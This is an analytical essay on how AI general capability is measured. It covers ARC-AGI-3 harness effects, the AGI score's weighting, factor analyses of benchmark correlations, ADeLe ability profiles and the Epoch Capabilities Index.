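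GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% depended on its harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second kind, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit the model's memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098.

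Two months later, which model came first depended on the harness. The standard scores below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the others from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Standard harness | Results page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Faisal attributes the higher scores of the OpenAI and Google models to the provider adapter, which presumably also raised the scores of Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second, so even ranking the models requires specifying the harness.

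OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. The Decoder reported that Chollet responded that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software made for the benchmark is not. He accepted that companies might then use different settings, provided they report the settings and the cost.

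The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who can also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness gives companies equal conditions, but its scores partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with a little reasoning and 35.2% with none, which would be odd if the test measured only learning ability. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

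A model's score may also depend on how it perceives the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) has the subtitle "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, a model may score low because it has trouble reading grids of numbers, even if it would plan well once it understood the scene.

### Refining the construct or moving the target

Each time models have come close to solving a version, ARC Prize has introduced or planned another. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test whether models can create new ideas. Critics can call these repeated replacements moving the goalposts, an old complaint in AI. People once said that a machine would need intelligence to play good chess, then changed their minds when a machine did it.

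Chollet answered that complaint in 2019. He argued that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task consists of acquiring skills across a broad range. By that standard, chess was a poor test from the start, so dropping it was a correction. His defenders can say the same about the early versions of ARC. The definition has stayed the same while the tests have come closer to it, first by using puzzles that are harder to solve with sheer computing power and then by counting actions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as a sharper version of the same construct. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a model had reached AGI, so it did not add this caveat only after a model scored well.

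The critics' best evidence is how ARC Prize chooses its tasks. It looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and says its benchmarks must advance as AI does. Scores on a new version start low because its makers selected tasks that current models fail. The 0.26% of March 2026 was accurate as a score, but anyone who read it as the distance to human-level learning would have been badly wrong by September. ARC Prize itself wrongly expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

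Chollet's answer to the chess complaint is also harder to defend now. He built ARC to test the ability to acquire skills rather than any one skill. If models can now pass it, then either they have the kind of intelligence he defined, at least for small puzzles and games, or ARC does not test that ability as he intended.

The scores suggest that ARC-AGI-3 measures something new. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling scores 2.55%. Differences in harness may explain part of this gap, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploring and finding a goal, which the static puzzles in the first two versions did not. ARC-AGI-2 looks like a refinement of the first test, and ARC-AGI-3 looks like a broader test. If ARC-AGI-4 tests invention, it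 will move further from the 2019 definition, since a person can learn quickly without having original ideas.

All three versions can also be read more narrowly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Some of the 2026 competition results fit this view. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. GPT-3 was more than two thousand times larger, so this model is very unlikely to have broad abilities.

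*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much larger system that scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, including agents that write and test programs for each puzzle and another agent that revises their answers. Nobody trained the system on the test games, but human engineering contributed substantially to its score, so by Chollet's own argument some of the intelligence it shows belongs to the developer.

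### Ten human abilities in one percentage

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They list such an adult's abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They cite work on the theory by Kevin McGrew, who is one of the co-authors.

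CHC theory arranges human abilities in three levels, as José Hernández-Orallo explains in *AI Evaluation* (2014). Many narrow abilities at the bottom group into broad ones in the middle, and general intelligence is at the top. Psychologists derived these levels by studying which test results rise and fall together in large samples of people. The theory also separates fluid intelligence, used on new problems, from crystallised knowledge, much as Chollet separates learning ability from acquired skill.

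The AGI score gives each of ten abilities a maximum of 10 points, so that 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
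| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows a model with top marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

Forecasting from the total is also misleading, because it treats the score as an interval scale, on which a point in mathematics equals a point in memory. At the past rate of 30 points in about two years, the remaining 43 would take about three more. But GPT-5 had no points left to gain in mathematics or in reading and writing, and its score for long-term memory storage had not changed.

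### How the weights can decide the winner

*A Definition of AGI* gives every ability a weight of 10% to reward breadth. That is a reasonable choice, but someone who wants an AI researcher or a companion for an elderly person might weight the abilities differently. An invented example with three abilities, each scored out of 100, shows how the choice of weights can matter.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory | Equal weights | Memory counted twice |
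|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 57 |

With equal weights, A leads by 2 points. If memory counts twice, B leads by 4.5, although neither model has changed. The list of abilities also sets the weights, even when every ability on it counts equally. If a psychologist splits memory into storage and retrieval, and gives each model its original memory score on both, two of the four abilities are now memory, so memory again counts twice. The AGI score makes this split and also counts working memory separately, so memory of some kind makes up 30% of the total.

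Some rankings are safe from this problem. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' scores on ability i, and wᵢ is its weight, A ranks above B when

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 0

GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any choice of positive weights. When each model is better at some abilities, as is often the case with models from rival companies, the order depends on the weights, and choosing them is a matter of judgement.

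Averaging is also a choice, and it lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. A model with no long-term storage could still score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the abilities. One simple alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5's 57% would then become 0, because one of its scores is 0. To call either figure correct, we would need a reason to think that general intelligence combines abilities in that way.

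### Whether the theories hold for machines

The extensive evidence for CHC theory comes from people, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' Wechsler results suggested that models' abilities do not always go together as they do in people. Whether model scores have a general factor of their own is a separate statistical question. Even if they do, the broad abilities beneath that factor might not be the ten on the list.

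Chollet warned against this use of the theory six years before the AGI score appeared. He wrote that psychologists still dispute the number and arrangement of the abilities, and that AI researchers should take such lists as inspiration at most. He also wanted to leave out crystallised abilities such as reading and writing, since a system that learns efficiently could acquire them. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together make up 30% of the AGI score. The two projects disagree about whether knowledge is part of intelligence, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other even if neither test is faulty.

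Chollet's definition has less empirical support than CHC theory. He offers it as a useful guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to the definition but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it, while accepting that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. This justifies studying efficient learning, but not treating an ARC score as a measure of intelligence in general.

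Evidence from outside the test could help both projects. Chollet himself asked for it in 2019, writing that the makers of an intelligence benchmark should establish the statistical relationship between success on it and success at a range of real-world tasks. ARC Prize has since claimed that the earlier versions "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs such as reasoning models and coding agents. This claim is about the timing of a few events, and scores on many other benchmarks also rose when those systems appeared. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real tasks, such as planning and adapting to the unexpected. But ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

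GPT-5.6 shows that a benchmark score can differ widely from other evidence of a model's ability. ARC Prize reports that it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. By then, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

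## The search for one general factor in model scores

The AGI score's list of abilities comes from research on people. Researchers can also apply the statistical methods from that research to AI models, by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If they do, a single number can summarise most of the differences between models. Teams that tried this found strong correlations, but they disagree about how many abilities explain them and whether a general ability is the right explanation.

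### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single hidden quantity, g, for general intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. Researchers have found similar factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

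*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, reviews the good evidence that g, the general factor, is useful. In people, g predicts education, job performance and health. Estimates of g from sets of tests that psychologists built independently correlate above 0.95, so it hardly matters which set someone takes. Without the same agreement between independent sets of tests, an aggregate score for AI would remain open to the objection that its makers chose the tasks and weights arbitrarily.

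A common way to extract a first factor is principal component analysis. Suppose researchers have the scores of many models on K benchmarks. They rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance K. They then find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights equal to 1 in total. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If λ₁ is the variance of the first component, λ₂ that of the second, and so on, the first component explains this share of the variance:

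share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K) = λ₁ / K

On the five benchmarks that Krakauer analysed, λ₁ is 4.50, so the share is 4.50 / 5, or 90%.

The share mostly restates the correlations. If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at r, then λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r and the share is λ₁/K. Five unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 20%, and five that correlate at 0.5 would give 60%. A high share is therefore not evidence for a general ability separate from the positive correlations. The share also depends on the number of tests and how similar they are, so it is risky to compare 90% for AI models with 40 or 50% for people. Psychologists deliberately include memory, speed and spatial puzzles in their tests, whereas Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of written questions about academic knowledge, mathematics or code.

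Factor analysis is related to principal component analysis, but it allows each test some error of its own, such as the effect of an odd question format, instead of treating all variation as shared.

### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language model results. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Using factor analysis, the team settled on three factors, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. They named these comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next words of a text) and reasoning, and concluded that language model capabilities are "not monolithic".

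Naming a factor takes judgement, and these names fit loosely. In the main analysis, the task most closely tied to the "reasoning" factor was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular falsehoods. Questions from the US law school admission test were only weakly tied to the factor. The lead author had classified TruthfulQA beforehand as a test of domain knowledge and the law school questions as a test of reasoning.

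The sample was also small, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The factor model scored 0.70 on a standard index of how well such models fit their data, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit from so few models, and ran a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples. It grouped most of the tasks the same way.

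Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They downloaded results for 3,862 from the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities (fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge). The tests correlated with one another at 0.73 on average, but the four abilities did not emerge as separate factors. The best statistical model had one general factor and a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. On average, a test correlated 0.81 with the general factor, which means the factor explained about 66% of the variance in scores (0.81 squared).

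The 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 unrelated models would. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from a few originals, and the final round of filtering relied on names. This filter treated two models of the same size as duplicates if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. Two adaptations of the same original with very different names could therefore count as separate models. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but those samples contained even more related models.

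Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. Their result and the finding of one general factor are therefore both compatible with a hierarchy like that of CHC theory, which places a general factor above several broad abilities. Researchers can emphasise either the broad abilities or the general factor.

### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as models develop. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because companies do not run old models on new benchmarks or report new models' results on old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the science test GPQA Diamond and the coding test HumanEval. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those scores.

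Some of that 90% reflects time, because later models tend to score higher on every benchmark. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this correction, the first component's share fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. The correction is incomplete, because companies often release a small and a large model on the same day, and the large one usually scores higher on every benchmark.

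He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of the general factor. In his account, companies at first all built bigger models and trained them on more data, so all abilities rose together. They then began to specialise, building some models that reason at length before answering and others that rely on tools such as code interpreters.

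The last figure, 64%, comes from only four models. To measure how large the first component could be by chance, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. With the seven models of the third period, one shuffle in twenty gave a share of about 64% or more. Four models would produce such shares by chance even more often, so the 64% does not establish that the last group had a general factor, let alone that the factor had weakened. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second factor in this period is only descriptive.

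The earlier drop has somewhat better support. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer considers this a real divergence between models. But his shuffling test shows only that each group had a general factor, not that the factor was stronger in one group than in the other. When he instead added models to a single pool one at a time, the first component's share on four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

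Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from every model's scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever they measure. Only departures from that value are informative, such as the positive correlations that remained between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53).

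Because the weights are nearly equal, a model's score on the general factor is close to a plain average of its rescaled benchmark scores, so the analysis does not provide a better measure than averaging. It supports averaging only to the extent that different weights give similar rankings when benchmarks correlate strongly, which holds best for models of very different quality.

### Correlations without a general ability

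Spearman's critics accepted his correlations but disputed his explanation for them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. The regularity alone does not show that such a capacity exists.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the regularity could arise without the capacity. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 independent abilities, so that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each test draws at random on 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. A second test that also draws on 500 will share about 250 with the first. If the abilities all vary equally, the correlation between the two tests is

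r = shared abilities / √(abilities in test 1 × abilities in test 2) = 250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

This is close to the average correlation in people, although the imaginary mind contains no general ability. The first component of five such tests would account for 60% of the variance. If each test draws on a fraction p of the abilities, the tests correlate at p. After removing the time trend, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71 among his five benchmarks. Thomson's scheme would produce the same correlation if each benchmark drew on 71% of a common pool of abilities. That is plausible for tests that all require a model to read English, follow instructions and work through a problem in writing.

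The two explanations predict the same correlations but different results when a developer improves a model. If one ability drives every score, improving it should raise them all, whereas if scores depend on many abilities, training can raise some and leave others unchanged or worse. Burnell and colleagues found a hint of the second pattern. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). However, the study compared existing models rather than running an experiment, so the instruction-trained models may have differed in other ways.

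If Thomson was right, an aggregate score can still be useful because it indicates how much of the common pool a model has, and so predicts results on other tests that draw on that pool. It is much less informative about jobs that need abilities the benchmarks leave out, such as remembering a client's case for several months. A psychologist who believes in g has a reason to expect the prediction to extend to new kinds of work, which the correlations alone don't provide.

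A general factor can appear in AI models' scores for additional reasons that don't involve a general ability. In an invented example, two models from 2023 and two from 2025 take two benchmarks.

| Model | Year | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that does better on X does worse on Y. Across all four models, however, the benchmarks correlate at 0.92, and the first component explains 96% of the variance. That component gives C and D identical scores, although each beats the other by 10 points on one benchmark. Rapid progress can therefore make ability look more general than it is. A forecaster comparing 2023 with 2025 loses little by using this single score, but it can't help a hospital or law firm choose between C and D.

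Developers also train nearly all models on large parts of the same internet, and Krakauer points out that this shared data could make scores correlate without any shared mechanism. Companies tune their models to well-known benchmarks too. A company that prepares thoroughly for one popular test probably prepares for the others, which would add to the correlation. Uneven preparation can instead weaken the correlation, as shown when rankings moved closer together in the experiment that gave models equal training before testing.

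The ADeLe Team, which takes a different approach to measuring abilities, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities that vary within the group of models tested. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the differences between them, so no factor appears for it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for storing long-term memories in the AGI score, so a factor analysis of similar models would miss this weakness. Human populations change slowly enough for psychologists to keep finding the same structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The team attributes conflicting results about the number of factors to these shifts and to the narrow choice of benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found one, and an analysis by Epoch AI found two.

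A factor score is also relative. Krakauer's scale sets the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, at 100. GPT-4's score of 58 places it between those two models but does not establish that it can do any particular job.

### Is the general factor just model size?

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns suspected that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found that the logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with their comprehension factor, and Ilić and Gignac had found that size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

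Kearns used a much larger sample of 4,395 openly available models and their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. This benchmark consists of multiple-choice puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the variation in this factor.

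His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as an influence on abilities and abilities as influences on scores. In simplified form, for a model with n parameters,

ability k = wₖ · log n + a part that size does not explain

score on a subtask = the weighted sum of the abilities + error specific to the subtask

The weights wₖ let size affect some abilities more than others. Before fitting the model, Kearns converts the scores using an S-shaped curve from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The conversion accounts for lucky guesses and stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, where a large change in ability may change the percentage only slightly.

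With these changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing and appeared even in fairly small models. The second covered sarcasm and everyday ideas about cause and effect, and the third covered multi-step puzzles that mostly the largest models could solve. Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for model size.

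Kearns's results support a weaker conclusion. He also fitted a version that used the S-shaped curve but left out size, and its three largest factors had nearly the same shares as when size was included, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Rescaling the scores, rather than accounting for size, therefore seems to break up the dominant factor. Size also leaves much of the positive manifold unexplained. When Kearns removed its effect from each subtask, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

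Even a close link with model size would not rule out a general ability. Larger models may do better across many benchmarks because their size gives them such an ability. Similarly, age predicts children's scores on almost every school test because older children have learned more, but the tests don't measure only age.

Rescaling makes it hard to count abilities, because the number of factors depends partly on how researchers space the scores. Benchmark percentages reliably show only how models rank, so researchers have to choose the spacing. Kearns found one dominant factor with one spacing, and two large factors and a smaller third with another.

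### Predicting results on new tasks

If estimates of ability measure something real, they should predict scores that weren't used to make them. Kearns tested this by setting aside one subtask at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to learn how those scores depend on the abilities, and predicted the top 20%. He compared his method with predictions from model size alone and with an existing method based on principal components.

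| Method | Average squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that used other subtasks did far better than size alone. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about models beyond their size, and it counts against treating the general factor as just a measure of size.

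There is little evidence that the structured capabilities model beats its closest rival. It had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single subtask, Temporal sequences, on which both methods did badly.

The test was also fairly easy because all 19 subtasks came from one benchmark and used the same multiple-choice format. Kearns acknowledges that results might differ for open-ended questions and that the puzzles do not resemble real-world work. His procedure also requires many models' scores on the new task before it can predict the rest. Someone who wants to give a model a new kind of job usually has no such scores.

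Researchers at Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València developed ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels") to make predictions for individual questions. They began with 18 abilities rather than extracting factors from the scores of a group of models. The abilities include attention, reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of different sciences, and the researchers wrote a scoring guide for each.

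Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method in three steps. The first is to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities. An olympiad proof, for example, demands far more quantitative reasoning than a simple sum. The second is to test a model on many rated questions and find, for each ability, the level of demand at which the model answers correctly half of the time. These levels make up its ability profile. The third is to compare the profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

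Because the ratings describe the questions, a model's profile does not depend on which other models took the test. ADeLe can therefore detect a weakness that all models share, which factor analysis cannot. The ratings also help explain why studies of "reasoning" disagree. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on tests with high demands.

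The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. For nine of the 14, including sets of questions from the SAT and the law school admission test, the two lists had nothing in common. The highest overlap was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. These results depend on ADeLe's ratings and its rules for what counts as measuring an ability, so they are a reason to examine the benchmarks more closely but are not conclusive.

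The team tested the predictions on 15 models using AUROC. This is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. For GPT-4o, the method scored 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.851 on questions from tasks it had not seen. The averages across the 15 models were about 0.82 and 0.80, so the method lost little accuracy on new tasks.

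Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, which appears to be the same result as the AUROC of 0.882. If so, the wording is misleading, because AUROC measures only how well the method orders questions by difficulty for a model, not the share of predictions that were right. A method could order the questions well and still greatly overestimate the model's chance of answering each one correctly, which would matter to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use. The 0.882 figure is also for familiar tasks, where prediction is easier.

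ADeLe comes closer than a single score to what practitioners need. In principle, a law firm could rate the demands of its own work and see which parts exceed a model's profile. But the published predictions concern benchmark questions with answers that researchers can mark right or wrong, and the 15 models all date from early 2025 or before and are far behind today's best. The ADeLe Team says the first version has limitations and needs updating for much more powerful models and agents.

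The team also found that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as researchers then test which ones help predict a given model's results. This is convenient for prediction, but it weakens any claim that the 18 abilities are the true components of intelligence, since a different list could predict about as well.

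## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a model one score, whereas the ADeLe method gives it 18, one for each ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the index from results on many benchmarks and presents it as a "general capability" scale. Epoch AI can use the index to compare models that never took the same tests, including models released years apart. It also uses the index to measure how fast AI is improving, which makes sense only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

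### How the index combines benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. For each model and benchmark, the method predicts

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness, or how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

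Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 1, and model A scores 88% on it while model B scores 27%. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27, A is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and B is 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. If the benchmark were twice as steep, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

The same arithmetic can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose A also scores 27% on a harder benchmark of the same steepness, and a newer model, E, which shares no benchmark with B, scores 50% on it. A is 1 unit below the harder benchmark's difficulty and E is level with it, so E is 1 unit above A. Since A is 3 units above B, E is 4 units above B.

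Nobody knows a benchmark's difficulty or steepness in advance. A program adjusts the values for all models and benchmarks together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The scores don't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a unit is. The predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The two models were 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of those units equals about 24 points on the index.

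The formula comes from item response theory, but the index treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. It can therefore use published averages when nobody has released models' answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If a benchmark's makers split it into two halves of similar difficulty and reported a score for each, it would count roughly twice, with no change to the questions or the answers.

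Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current index, which covers 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of these benchmarks itself and takes 32 from public leaderboards. For the other 14, including MMLU, SuperGLUE and GSM8K, it uses scores that developers report. A model needs at least four scores to be included.

Epoch AI adjusts some scores before it fits the curves. It rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, and it allows for known errors in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so a score of 57% there counts as full marks. When a model has several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, the index uses the model's best score on each benchmark, which may be higher than a customer would get with the default settings.

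### What the index does well

The index largely solves the problem of saturation. On FrontierMath, GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much more capable. On WinoGrande, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100%. Neither benchmark alone can track progress from GPT-2 to o3, but a chain of overlapping benchmarks can, because it includes tests easy enough to distinguish between the older models and others hard enough to distinguish between the newer ones.

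In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Extending that trend to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's method gives a 90% probability that a new leading model will score between 164 and 174, so this score is at the upper edge of the range. One score is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

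The scale also agrees with a measure that the original fit did not use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both measures, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%.

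This is evidence of predictive validity, but only for results on another set of test tasks. Repeating the check with today's index would require removing METR's results first, because Epoch AI has since added them. It has also added the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on paid freelance projects.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index. Their index scores are evidence that they beat other models on benchmarks, but not that they have reached the level of a competent employee.

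Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies' preparation for well-known benchmarks inflates the results. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and from benchmarks that none of them had. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also can't detect preparation that raises scores on both sets, such as practice with a common question format.

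### General capability and "Claudiness"

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so a model that is better on one benchmark should be better on all of them. Ho and colleagues accept that this is not literally true, but chose this formula because it was the simplest version to try. It works fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

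Some of the errors follow a pattern that a single capability cannot explain. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions in benchmark scores. The first component explained about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a general factor would. That share is well below Krakauer's 90%, which is not surprising because Burnham's data also covered video, games and computer use.

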